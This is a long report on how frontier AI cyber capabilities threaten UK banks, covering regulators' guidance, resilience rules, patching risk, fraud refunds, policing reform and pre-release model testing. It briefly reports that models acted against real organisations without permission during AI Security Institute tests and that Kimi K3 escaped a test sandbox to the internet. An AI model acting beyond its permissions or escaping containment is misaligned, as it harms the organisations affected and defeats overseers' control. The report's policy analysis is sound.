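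Five days after the November report, AISI announced that OpenAI's models had beaten its Zero Energy network. Models have improved quickly and open-weight models have followed, so two of the three conditions for the FPC's worst scenario have been met. The middle scenario still fits the evidence best, because nobody has shown a model staying hidden inside a defended bank, and the attackers that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described in November were using known weaknesses. Banks can do most about the third condition, which is whether firms can fix their systems fast enough.

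### Why past incidents stayed small

But many incidents have caused no financial crisis. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike knocked Microsoft systems offline around the world. Payroll companies' clients could not log in, and some employees were paid late (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). In February 2026 a ransomware attack on the American payment processor BridgePay left some shops and local governments taking only cash. Chase and Wells Fargo, two of the largest US banks, had temporary disruptions in the autumn.

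The US Federal Reserve disclosed that a system it uses to monitor banks went offline in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Revolut and Fed Incidents Expose New Risks Inside Banking's Trust System* (2026). The same week, the financial technology company Revolut was reported to have fallen for fake government requests. Central banks were watching closely when the PHP flaws leaked in October, according to Morina's *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (2026), but the visible damage was mostly websites that their owners had taken down as a precaution.

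These cases show that the financial system can keep working when one part fails temporarily. They are weaker evidence about how it would handle a longer or more destructive attack. The CrowdStrike failure most resembled the shared-supplier case in the table, but the company knew which update was to blame, customers' data survived and no attacker was trying to stop the repair. By contrast, the Cabinet Office's scenario involves damaged data and a useless backup.

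Two decades without a disaster are also compatible with a risk that a central bank ought to take seriously. If a disaster had a 2% chance of happening each year, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of going 20 years without one. Most of those two decades also came before any model could complete a simulated attack.

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) says the UK financial system "has remained resilient", but the phrase follows a sentence about the Middle East conflict. The November finding likewise concerns higher interest rates and volatile markets. Banks did well in both episodes, but a shock such as a jump in oil prices doesn't test whether a bank can rebuild its account records after a cyber attack. Having plenty of capital and cash does make a bank better placed to survive a run after such an attack.

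According to Tronco, the IMF found in April 2024 that the most extreme cyber losses had reached $2.5bn (about £1.9bn), more than four times their 2017 level. That is nearly one and a half times what customers of UK Finance's members lost to fraud in 2025. The IMF warned that such incidents can cause funding problems and even threaten a company's solvency. A loss of that size could ruin a small firm, but a large, profitable bank could probably survive it.

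The estimate is from two years before Mythos, so it can't account for the newest models. Lost money is also an incomplete measure of the danger. If a payment network went down for a week, it might lose fairly little itself, but the people and companies that use it could go without wages and supplies.

In a survey of 25 central banks published on 1 December, more than 70% said that losing their country's largest payment provider for 24 hours would be a critical or significant threat to financial stability. They were judging how bad such an outage would be, not how likely it was. Of the banks surveyed, 92% also said that offline digital payments were unavailable or existed only in limited or proprietary forms. Giesecke+Devrient, one of the survey's two publishers, sells payment technology and so has an interest in that finding.

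The British government's estimates of likelihood are very broad. In July it added a CrowdStrike-style "digital outage" to the National Risk Register, with financial systems among the services that could shut down. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the likelihood of such an outage as anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact as moderate to catastrophic. Ranges this wide are a reason to prepare, but they don't help much in deciding how worried to be.

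Timing could matter as much as the size of an attack. Most firms can wait a day if a settlement system fails when markets are calm. But during a market crash, investment funds that have borrowed to buy government bonds may owe their lenders cash that same day, and a settlement failure could leave them unable to sell assets to raise it. A hostile state could deliberately attack on such a day. The FPC noted in July that geopolitical tension makes cyber attacks more likely and that one could coincide with other stresses.

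A criminal gang has less reason to bring down the financial system, because it wants a victim that can still pay. The NCSC doesn't expect AI to change what attackers want. The Cabinet Office lists its worst-case scenario under "state threats", although it says criminals could be responsible. A gang could still cause more disruption than it intends if the supplier it holds to ransom is one that many banks depend on.

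## What must UK banks do about it?

UK banks can fix their systems faster and get better at restoring them after an attack, though they can't control how fast AI improves or who gets hold of it. On 15 May 2026, just over five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury set out what they wanted firms to do in their *joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience*. Most of the advice under its five headings begins with "firms should". According to a footnote, the statement isn't meant to introduce new expectations, so what banks must do still comes from older rules.

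### The five headings

On governance, the authorities want directors to understand frontier AI well enough to set strategy and budgets. They single out systems that their makers no longer support. For instance, a board that has put off replacing a 20-year-old payments program should reconsider, because the next flaw in it may never be patched. Firms should also consider whether they have the right insurance.

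Firms should sort, rank and fix security flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate. If 400 flaws turn up in a week, staff need a quick way to tell which ones affect machines that outsiders can reach.

The advice on third parties covers suppliers and open-source software. A bank should know which outside programs and services it has built into its network. When the PHP flaws leaked in October, a bank with an up-to-date list of these could have found its PHP servers in minutes, rather than having to search for them while attackers were searching too.

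Protection means limiting what an intruder can reach. A password stolen from a branch shouldn't give access to the payments system, and customer files should be encrypted so that a copy is unreadable without the key. The authorities also suggest automated and AI-enabled defences that can keep pace with AI-driven attacks.

Finally, firms should be able to respond to disruption and recover from it quickly. For this, the authorities mostly refer them to advice published in October 2025. Bailey went further in his August letter to the G20 and told firms they should be able to rebuild important systems on empty machines.

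Nearly all of this would have been good advice ten years ago. It still applies because the AI-using attackers that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described in November were exploiting known weaknesses, which ordinary patching and access controls defend against.

### What is binding?

The binding requirements are the UK's operational resilience rules. Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep vital services running, or restore them quickly, when systems fail or are attacked. Each bank must list its important services, such as payments and cash withdrawals, and set an "impact tolerance" for each, meaning the longest disruption that customers or the financial system could bear. Since 31 March 2025, the rules have required banks to be able to stay within those limits in "severe but plausible" conditions.

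Suppose a bank sets a two-day limit on disruption to payments. It breaks this rule if it would need five days to recover from a plausible ransomware attack, even if it follows all the advice on AI-enabled defences. Ignoring that advice does not itself break the rule, as long as the bank could still restore payments within the limit.

AI can therefore make the rule stricter without anyone rewriting it. An attack that hits a bank and its main supplier on the same night may have seemed far-fetched in 2022. If it now counts as plausible, the bank must be able to recover from it within the same two-day limit.

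Regulators can fine firms and the people who run them. In 2023 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's botched 2018 move to a new computer system.

In November 2026, the regulators published draft guidance on how existing rules apply to cyber security. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the guidance is mainly for banks, building societies and insurers, but also covers payment companies and investment exchanges. The regulators also published a set of non-binding AI practices alongside it. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that these practices call for continuous monitoring of weaknesses instead of periodic checks, starting with systems that face the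 outside world. Boards should also ask for evidence that controls will work during an incident, not only that they are well designed.

### The suppliers

UK banks are responsible for checking their suppliers and having a plan in case one fails, even when regulators also oversee those suppliers. A mid-sized bank has little power to make Amazon change how it runs a data centre, so the UK's regime for critical third parties lets regulators oversee such companies directly. The Treasury has designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Regulators were due to begin overseeing them on 13 July 2026, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026).

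Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list, although UK Finance (2026) noted in July that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) had named frontier AI providers among the outside companies whose failure could disrupt several firms. The Bank expects resilience from important technology suppliers that have not been designated.

More than 40% of the cyber incidents reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party, according to Financial Planning Today. From 18 March 2027, firms must follow new rules on reporting incidents and supplier dependencies, as RegTech Analyst's *FCA tightens third-party reporting amid rising cyber risk* explains. These reports should help regulators spot when dozens of firms rely on the same small supplier, which no single bank can see from its own contracts.

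### How supervisors check

CBEST, the Bank of England's main test of cyber defences, is a simulated attack on a bank's live systems. At the regulators' request, the bank hires one specialist company to work out who would plausibly attack it and how, and another to imitate those attackers. Only a small group of staff know about the test, so the security team responds as it would to real intruders. Afterwards, the bank agrees with its supervisors on what it will fix.

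STAR-FS uses much the same method, but the firm runs more of the test itself and supervisors are less involved. That makes it practical for firms that would rarely or never go through CBEST.

Neither test has a pass mark. Skilled testers often reach at least some of their targets, and a bank learns little from an easy test. Supervisors are more concerned if the bank's security team never noticed the testers, or if the bank doesn't fix the weaknesses they found.

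The Bank is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do, according to Business Quarter. UK Finance reported that in July the Bank was considering AI scenarios for both CBEST and STAR-FS that emphasise attacks that hit several firms and leave less time to respond.

A CBEST test with a frontier model as the attacker would show how well a model does against a real bank with a security team watching, which is the most obvious gap in the public tests. The public would probably learn only the general lessons, because CBEST results are confidential. The test would also be risky, because models have acted against real organisations without permission during the AI Security Institute's tests, and that would be dangerous in a bank's live payment system.

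The Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST), planned for 2027, will examine how individual firms and the wider sector respond and restore services after something has gone wrong. It will include a frontier AI scenario. In the Bank's earlier cyber stress tests, a group of banks and other financial firms worked through an imaginary incident hour by hour, considering what they would do and what it would mean for everybody else.

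Those tests were exploratory, and individual firms did not pass or fail. A useful measure of failure is whether payments due that day get made. But this can mislead, because a bank that restarts on time with corrupted records could send thousands of wrong payments. It might do less harm by staying shut another day to check the records.

The authorities are rehearsing as well. In October, an industry group simulated the loss of a global cloud provider. The authorities planned a December exercise to practise coordinating their response to several frontier AI incidents at once. The Bank may also make AI the theme of its next system-wide exercise on financial markets, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), though it had not decided by October. That exercise could cover trading agents that all sell at once, which is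 a separate risk from cyber crime.

### The patching dilemma

On 17 June 2012, technicians at the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) upgraded the software that controlled its overnight processing of customers' accounts. When they noticed problems, they removed the upgrade without testing the effects of removing it. The old version was not compatible with what the new one had left behind, and a backlog of overnight work built up.

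The failure affected more than 6.5 million customers in the UK. Some couldn't see their correct balance or make a mortgage payment on time, and some businesses couldn't pay their staff. The disruption lasted weeks for some customers. Regulators fined the bank £56m in 2014. No criminal was involved, and the technicians had been trying to undo a mistake.

The FPC fears more accidents of this kind as banks patch faster. If each update has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious outage, a bank that installs 100 updates a year has about a 10% chance of at least one outage. With 500 updates a year, the chance rises to 39%, or to 63% if hurried testing also doubles the risk of each update.

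Waiting to patch a flaw is also dangerous. The regulators say advanced AI can let attackers exploit one within hours or days, rather than weeks or months. In the survey by the Bank and the FCA, 64% of respondents said frontier AI had increased their managers' attention to patching and vulnerability management more than to anything else.

If attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, as VulnCheck's figures suggest, only about seven of those 500 updates would fix a flaw that anyone exploits. The bank doesn't know in advance which seven, but it can make a reasonable guess by starting with systems that outsiders can reach and flaws that attackers are already using. It can test the other updates properly.

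Banks can also make each update safer. They can install it on a few machines first and practise removing it, which would have helped RBS. Where a patch isn't ready, they can switch off the faulty feature or cut the machine off from the network. The regulators encourage "hot patching", in which software updates itself without interrupting the service. That suits modern systems running on many interchangeable machines much better than a single old mainframe at the centre of a bank, where a failed update does the most damage.

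The joint statement tells firms to control the operational risks of fixing flaws faster, but a bank still has to decide how much testing to give up for speed. Regulators could criticise a bank for testing too little or for fixing flaws too slowly.

### Banks' own use of AI

In the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey, 86% of responding financial firms were using AI, up from 75% in 2024. The 196 respondents included insurers and investment firms as well as banks, and the regulators cautioned that changes in who answered limit the comparison, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Operations and IT had the largest share of the reported AI systems, at about 31%.

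Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. But only 2% had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement, and no more than 9% expected to let agents do things like initiate payments within the next year. This caution helps security, because a criminal can't trick an agent into sending money if it isn't able to send any.

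Human oversight may slow down defence. The joint statement suggests that defences should be as fast as the attacks, while the November practices call for human oversight "capable of changing outcomes". If an intruder can cross a network in minutes, waiting for a manager's approval may take too long. A sensible compromise would be to let the software disconnect a suspicious laptop by itself, which is easy to reverse, but require a person's approval before it shuts down payments.

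Some UK firms have access to very strong models. In July the Bank started a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum for financial institutions with this access, together with regulators, the Treasury and the NCSC. The forum's membership suggests that other institutions lack access. The American companies that build the strongest models decide who can use them.

A bank outside the group can still use publicly available models, as Calif did to find its PHP attack, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. In September, an FCA review of firms' experience found that AI was improving their discovery and analysis of cyber problems, but that the controls and processes around a model mattered too (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). According to the November practices, staff also have to check an advanced model's findings, because it can give different answers when it assesses the same system twice.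 For many banks, fixing the problems will be harder than finding them.

Banks often don't understand the AI they buy. Wraight reported that only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for their own systems, and that 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms rate as most important, up from 35% in 2024.

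Fraud detection is an older use of AI. In the 2024 survey, firms named fighting fraud and money laundering among the areas where they saw the greatest benefits from AI, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. A typical system scores each payment by how unusual it looks. For example, a large transfer to a new payee would stand out if the customer normally pays only bills.

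Scams are difficult to screen for because they are rare. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a scam, and a bank's system catches 90% of scams but wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. Out of a million payments, it catches 90 of the 100 scams but also flags nearly 10,000 honest payments, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. Blocking every flagged payment would infuriate customers, so somebody has to contact them, which costs money.

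### Who pays for a scam?

Since 7 October 2024, a UK bank has normally had to refund a customer who was tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 and usually within five working days. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The sending bank can deduct up to £100 from the refund, unless the customer is vulnerable. It can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud.

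The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities, but not transfers abroad or money that victims move to their own cryptocurrency wallet before losing it. Victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud still lost about £225m in 2025 after refunds. Banks normally refund unauthorised fraud in full.

The split changes which precautions are worth paying for. If each of the 90 scams among the roughly 10,000 flagged payments above were for £2,000, and a phone call would stop it, calling about every flagged payment would prevent £180,000 of losses, or about £18 per call. When victims bore the loss, a bank saved none of this directly. Now the sending bank saves half, about £9 per call, so a call that costs £5 is worth making.

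If a call costs £12, the two banks together would still gain from it, but the sending bank would lose £3 because half of the saving goes to the receiving bank. However, the receiving bank now has a financial reason to look for money mules among its customers, and it had little when it paid nothing.

Banks can now hold a suspicious payment for up to four working days, which gives the victim time to talk to someone other than the criminal. AI could weaken this defence if a chatbot coaches victims on what to tell the bank. The refund rules don't help banks stop the fake celebrity videos that start many scams, and they put none of the cost on the social media companies that showed them.

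### Too weak, too slow or too hard on small firms?

In January 2026, before Mythos, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance, and called for AI-specific stress tests. The FCA has since reviewed AI in retail finance (Computer Weekly, *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review*, 2026), and the Bank has put frontier AI into its 2027 stress test.

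The authorities have published plenty of advice but few new requirements. In April the FCA published *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025* (2026), a summary of what up to 140 firms had learned from one another. Like the joint statement, the September review and the two November documents, it says it sets no new rules. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, defended this approach in November, saying, "Our response shouldn't always be more rules." He said firms had asked for clarity about what good cyber resilience looks like.

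Rathi has a good argument, because detailed rules take a long time to make. The FCA consulted on its new incident reporting rules in December 2024, and they take effect 27 months later. If officials had begun drafting a rule when Mythos appeared, and it took as long, it would arrive in July 2028 and describe very old models. A duty to recover within two days doesn't go out of date in the same way.

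The complaint about speed is harder to answer. The regime for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025, but regulators were not due to oversee any supplier under it for another 18 months. The consultation on the draft guidance runs until 26 February 2027. If open-weight models continue to trail the leading models by as much as they have recently, criminals could have access to one as capable as GPT-6 Astra by then. In October 2026 the FCA received its second-highest monthly number of cyber incident reports in the past five years, according to Financial News, although the scare over PHP may account for some of them.

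Small firms' most effective complaints have been about refunds. The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the refund rules, first set the limit at £415,000 per claim. Payment companies warned that a few large claims could ruin a small firm, and the regulator cut the limit to £85,000 shortly before the rules took effect. It said the lower limit would still cover more than 99% of claims, but the exceptions can include people who lose their life savings.

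The regulators already ask less of smaller firms on cyber security. Most firms that only the FCA regulates will be able to report an incident on a short form, and the draft guidance is mainly for larger or more heavily regulated firms. This is fair to a company with two IT staff, but cheap AI attacks make such companies more worth attacking. In the FPC's middle scenario, a smaller supplier fails and takes several firms down with it.

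## Who investigates these crimes in the UK, and can they keep up?

In England and Wales, 43 local police forces investigate these crimes, along with regional units and two bodies with national roles, the City of London Police and the National Crime Agency (NCA).

The City of London Police has led the national response to fraud since 2006, when the Home Office accepted a recommendation that a specialist force should coordinate complex financial investigations, according to Police Professional. The force has since set up units for insurance fraud, card and payment crime, and intellectual property crime. Its own district has only about 8,600 residents, though 676,000 people work there. *Strengthening the Law Enforcement Response to Fraud* (Kimbell, 2026) explains that the force also runs the national reporting service and coordinates fraud work far outside its district.

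The NCA leads on serious and organised crime, including the biggest frauds, and can direct police forces to act. Regional organised crime units pursue gangs that work across force boundaries. Local forces investigate many of the remaining cases and visit vulnerable victims, some of whom are at risk of harming themselves.

Responsibility for cyber-dependent crime is less clear. Lord Hanson, the fraud minister, told the House of Lords in January that the NCA dealt with cyber crime, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Police Service Debate* (2026). But the *Overall summary* by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, described the City force as the national lead for both fraud and cybercrime. Both can be true because the City's commissioner coordinates cyber policing on behalf of the country's police chiefs, while the NCA takes on the most serious cases. A large bank with an intruder in its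 network would probably deal with the NCA, and a small firm with its regional unit or local force.

### From a victim's report to an investigation

Someone who has sent money to a fake investment platform should ring their bank first, because it has the best chance of stopping the payment. They then contact Report Fraud, the successor to Action Fraud, by phone or online. The City of London Police runs the service for England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

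Staff review her report and decide whether to send it to a police force. If 40 other victims have reported the same bank account, the police have a much stronger case than from her report alone.

What happens next depends on the force that receives the case. In a report from the Action Fraud years, the inspectorate found that the City force led effectively but had limited influence over how other forces responded. A chief constable short of detectives for burglaries and assaults can give the teacher's case low priority, and the national lead force can do little about it.

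The City of London Police says the average time to review a report, decide where to send it and update the victim fell from 37 days to five between January and June 2026. This figure does not measure how quickly anyone investigates the report.

More than 180,000 victims received an "outcome" in the same six months. The public makes about 349,000 fraud reports a year, so this is roughly one outcome per report. But an outcome can be just an explanation of why the police closed the case, with advice on avoiding another scam. In its announcement, the force gave an average satisfaction score of 93% but not the share of reports that ended in a charge, so these figures don't show whether faster sorting leads to more prosecutions.

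Police made 557 arrests during this year's Operation Henhouse, a month-long national campaign against fraud. The public makes about 29,000 fraud reports in an average month, or 52 for each of those arrests. This ratio is a rough guide to the scale of the problem, not a detection rate, because many arrests don't lead to charges and one gang may be behind hundreds of reports. But police presumably make fewer arrests in ordinary months.

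The police also froze or seized £27.1m in money and goods during the campaign. That is about a quarter of what customers of UK Finance's members lost in an average month in the first half of 2026, though some of the £27.1m may have come from older frauds.

### How much policing does fraud get?

Fraud accounts for 46% of crime but receives only around 1% of police resources, according to the City of London Corporation. Taken literally, those shares mean the average non-fraud crime gets about 84 times as much in police resources as the average fraud.

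This exaggerates the neglect. Police have plenty of work that the crime survey doesn't count, such as shoplifting and searches for missing people. A stabbing deserves more of a detective's time than a stolen card number whose owner already has a refund. The 1% figure comes from an organisation that wants more money for fraud policing. But even if fraud received 5% of police resources, the ratio would still be about 16 to one.

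The Home Office plans to spend more than £250m on its Fraud Strategy between 2026 and 2029. That is about £83m a year over three years, or 0.6% of the £14.4bn it estimates fraud cost the economy in 2023–24. The police will get only part of the money, because the strategy also pays for things such as publicity campaigns.

The City of London Corporation pays for some of this national work too. It gives the force £37m a year in money and free premises for its local and national duties, according to its *City of London responds to Home Office Fraud Strategy* (2026). It also contributed £13.2m to setting up Report Fraud and will pay £2.5m a year towards running it. Its £600m Salisbury Square development, due to open in 2027, will house a new police headquarters and 18 courts for economic crime. The courts could shorten the wait for a trial, but only once detectives have built a case.

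### Skills in cyber crime and AI

Much of the City force's cyber work helps businesses protect themselves. Officers in its Cyber Griffin programme, founded in 2017, teach beginners how to stay safe from attacks and run exercises in which managers decide how to respond to a simulated attack. They assess companies' defences with a tool originally developed by the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The force also leads a national network of Cyber Resilience Centres, and more than 29,000 small and medium-sized organisations have signed up for their services.

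All of this is useful against criminals who exploit known weaknesses, as November's AI-using attackers did. The Corporation's account of the programmes suggests that the force knows about cyber crime, but it doesn't mention AI, so it isn't evidence that the force's detectives are ready for attackers with frontier models.

The main investment in police AI is a new national centre, Police.AI. The government is giving it £115m over three years to test AI tools and spread them across forces, according to RUSI's *Police Reform at a Glance*. The centre is meant to help policing as a whole, so fraud investigators will have to compete with other police teams for its support.

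### The National Police Service

In January 2026, the government announced plans for a new National Police Service that would absorb the NCA, counter-terrorism policing and the national work of the regional units. It would also become the lead agency for fraud, economic crime and cyber crime. The Home Office confirmed the transfer in its March Fraud Strategy.

Ministers left the City force's role undecided. They could move its specialist units into the new service or let the force keep doing the work under the service's direction. Hanson told the Lords that ministers would consider whether "the City of London Police ultimately keeps that provision".

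The NCA and the regional units would probably move early in the next Parliament. If the current Parliament runs its full term, the next will begin in mid-2029, so the main transfer is more than two years away. If the doubling time that the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 held until then, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow nearly a hundredfold.

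The government also wants fewer, larger local forces by the end of the next Parliament, according to the terms of reference for its *Independent review of police force structures*. CoPaCC's *Thames Valley OPCC* (2026), a briefing on the reforms, gives that deadline as July 2034. The decision about the City's specialists depends partly on the review's findings.

In March, ministers chose Lord Hogan-Howe, a former commissioner of London's Metropolitan Police, to lead the review (*Lead of independent review on new number of forces appointed*). As commissioner, he saw "good argument" for merging his force with the City of London Police and the British Transport Police (BBC, *Terror review suggests London police forces should merge*). But he was talking about the response to a terrorist attack, so he may not hold the same view about fraud.

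The present commissioner, Mark Rowley, supports the national service and wants to cut the 43 forces to between eight and ten. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Commissioner to warn policing is heading for failure without biggest overhaul* (2026), he was due to say in a speech on 6 November that police organised for local threats were facing criminals from all over the world. The same preview put police spending at around 0.7% of GDP, down from 0.9% in 2010.

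### Should the City keep its specialists?

Ministers argue that different kinds of serious crime increasingly overlap. A gang might steal a company's customer records, use them in scams and launder the proceeds, leaving the City force, the NCA and several local forces each handling part of the same case. A single body could keep the evidence together and move specialists where they were most useful. It would also inherit the NCA's power to direct other forces, which would address the weakness the inspectorate found in the City's role.

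The City of London Corporation fears that a service responsible for both terrorism and fraud would prioritise terrorism. It also argues that full centralisation could weaken the link with local officers, who see victims in person, and damage specialist skills that took years to develop. The City's ties to the private sector matter because banks, insurers and phone companies hold much of the evidence. City AM's *Good policing is the unsung pillar of growth*, which supports the City's case, calls the Square Mile the only major financial centre with a dedicated force of this scale and specialism.

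The City of London Corporation says the force saved the financial industry £55.5m in a year, and that its specialist unit has prevented £800m of card and payment fraud since it began. These figures include fraud that never happened, which is hard to measure. Even if the annual figure is right, it is less than 5% of what customers of UK Finance's members lose to fraud in a year.

The Corporation's warning about priorities partly undermines its own case. It says fraud has never been properly funded, but the City force has led the national response for the past 20 years. If the problem is underinvestment, as the Corporation argues, rather than how the police are organised, neither moving detectives to a new employer nor leaving them where they are will help much. The Corporation's request for a protected fraud budget is more persuasive than its defence of the present structure.

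However, the Corporation accepts that the National Police Service should lead, and wants it to delegate some fraud work to the City and other forces, which is close to one of the government's own options. The two sides still have to agree on who sets priorities and controls the budget. Ministers also have a financial reason to keep the City involved, because the Corporation might stop paying £37m a year if the work moved elsewhere.

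In *A new national police force is the right move*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Rowland supports the national service but finds the case for merging local forces much weaker. She worries that decisions about priorities could move too far from the places they affect. A government could follow her advice by creating the national service without restructuring all the local forces.

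Bailey's position in this argument is uncertain. Hunt and Koopman thought he appeared to back the City force, but in the remarks they quoted he doesn't mention the National Police Service or say who should employ the specialists.

### Offenders abroad and money that moves in minutes

Over two-thirds of frauds have an international element, according to the Home Office. It names West Africa, Eastern Europe, India and China as persistent sources, along with compounds in Southeast Asia whose operators move to another country when the authorities close in. Callers can hide their location and make a UK number appear on the victim's phone. British detectives can't arrest someone in Cambodia, so they need help from local police, who may have other priorities. Some offenders are much closer. Investigators recently found a compound with dozens of workers on the Isle of Man.

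The stolen money is often harder to recover than the criminals are to catch. Suppose the Leeds teacher sends her £8,000 at 10:00. By 10:05 a money mule has split it between four accounts, and by 10:30 the gang has turned it into cryptocurrency. If she realises at lunchtime, the money has already left those accounts, so Report Fraud's five-day average makes no difference to getting it back. Detectives can trace the money later, but an order to freeze an account only covers what is still in it.

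AI could make this mismatch worse, because a gang can start another thousand chatbot conversations in an afternoon, while training a good fraud detective takes years. If reports doubled with the same number of detectives, they would have half as much time for each report.

The Home Office accepts that pursuing offenders won't prevent most of the harm. It has committed £31m to an Online Crime Centre, due to start work in April 2026. Police, intelligence agencies, banks, phone companies and technology firms can combine their data there to block calls, freeze accounts and take down websites. If 40 victims report the same phone number, a phone company can block it even if the police never identify the caller, so a report can be useful after the police have closed the case.

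But this depends on companies outside finance. Social media, messaging and call platforms featured in 53% of the authorised push payment (APP) frauds reported in 2023, according to the Home Office. Panszi recorded that Nik Adams, the City force's deputy commissioner, had a chance to tell the chancellor in July 2025 that technology firms needed to do more.

On 14 October, a month after the police dinner, Bailey made a similar demand, calling on social media companies to take greater responsibility for online fraud (Koopman, 2026, *Bailey demands crackdown on 'downright criminal' social media fraud*). These companies can remove a fake investment advert before anyone sends money, without knowing who placed it or from which country.

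## Should AI models be tested or held back before release?

Bailey asked social media companies to do more to stop online scams before they reached victims. He has asked governments and AI developers to act even earlier, before criminals can get hold of a powerful model.

### What has Bailey asked for?

In his Mansion House speech of 14 July 2026, *Growth and regulation*, Bailey called for "much stronger co-ordination" of testing before frontier models "go into wide circulation". He wanted public authorities to run the first tests, and to coordinate them internationally because computer systems cross borders. New models would then be tested across critical national infrastructure, which includes essential services such as power, telecoms and payments.

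That last step would add to the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI uses simulated networks to measure how dangerous a model is. If a power company's staff run the same model on their own systems, they find flaws they can fix before criminals have a model as capable.

Bailey repeated the request in his July letter to the Daily Mail. In his August letter to the G20, he asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment" as a priority, according to the FSB. The summary published with the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) adds that this should happen "on a global basis". His reason was that the risks "will not respect national borders", as quoted in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026). But both FSB summaries specify only "appropriate steps", leaving each government to decide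 what to do.

He went a little further in Zurich on 9 November, in a lecture that the Bank of England (2026) lists as "Central Bank independence in today's world". EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026) paraphrases him as calling for tests before and after release, and for better systems for reporting and monitoring incidents and acting on what they reveal. Incident reports could help a good deal with crime, because if a gang finds a way round one developer's safeguards, other developers can block the same trick only if somebody tells them about it.

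In June, fake images of Bailey himself in a fight with the politician Nigel Farage spread on the social network X. He told the BBC that the Bank had struggled to trace them and needed the technology sector's help (Dina, 2026, *'Not everybody always wins'*).

### Did he call for a "kill switch"?

On 30 September the trade publication Central Banking ran an article headlined *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). A kill switch is a control that shuts a system down at once. Bailey published an essay on frontier AI that day, but the passages other outlets quoted don't include the phrase "kill switch".

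Bailey asked whether society should "retain the ability to intervene", set boundaries for these systems and revise those boundaries as the technology changes, and he answered "unequivocally yes". Intervening could mean switching a model off, limiting who can use it or making its developer test it again, so "kill switch" looks like a journalist's summary of a broader idea. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026), the Bank had separately been exploring kill switches for AI trading programs, which may be why the phrase came to mind.

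Bailey listed cyber threats among the risks that central banks must guard against, but the essay was not mainly about crime. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) quotes his worry about models that improve themselves, a process he compared to a closed loop in which the model "progressively governs itself".

Bailey proposed starting with "rigorous model testing", before and after deployment. He wrote that a formal regulatory framework might emerge over time but was "not, in my view, the right place to start". Regulators could later turn the test results into standards for the financial system. He seems to have meant that testing should come first in time, although the headline of Harding's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026) suggests he considered it more important than regulation.

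There is a good case for testing models before writing detailed rules, because detailed rules about AI go out of date quickly. But a test alone doesn't stop a release. The Bank of England's stress tests work because regulators can make a weak bank raise more capital. Bailey wanted testing to ensure that intervention is "both possible and effective". That requires someone with the power to hold back a model that performs badly, and a way to decide what counts as performing badly.

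### Testing and delay

Testing a model before release can reduce crime. If a developer learns that its model can break into a company network, it can strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or postpone the launch. It can also warn software makers about any flaws the model has found in their products. OpenAI, for example, had pulled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of September because the model fell short on safety, according to a headline that Business Matters ran alongside Ingham's article.

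Moonshot AI still released Kimi K3's weights within days of the British and American test results. AISI warned that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026).

The release of Kimi's weights is irreversible. They take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so anyone who downloads them can keep a copy on a portable hard drive. A kill switch would be useless because Moonshot can't turn off other people's copies, whereas Anthropic can turn off the computers that run Claude. Testing an open-weight model after release can warn defenders about it, but it can't lead to a recall.

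Tests can also understate what a well-funded criminal could do with a model. Testing has its own dangers too. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment and reached the internet, without causing direct harm.

Delaying a model's release helps if people use the time to fix flaws. PHP's maintainers needed 71 days to repair the flaw that Calif reported in August, so holding back a model for two months after finding such a flaw would not have been long enough. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how another Chinese company, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the cyber security risk. The best time for an open-weight developer to wait is before publishing the weights, when it can still change its mind. But a rival may release an equally capable model sooner. If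 one company waits six months and the other waits two, criminals get the capability after two months.

### Vetted users and misuse filters

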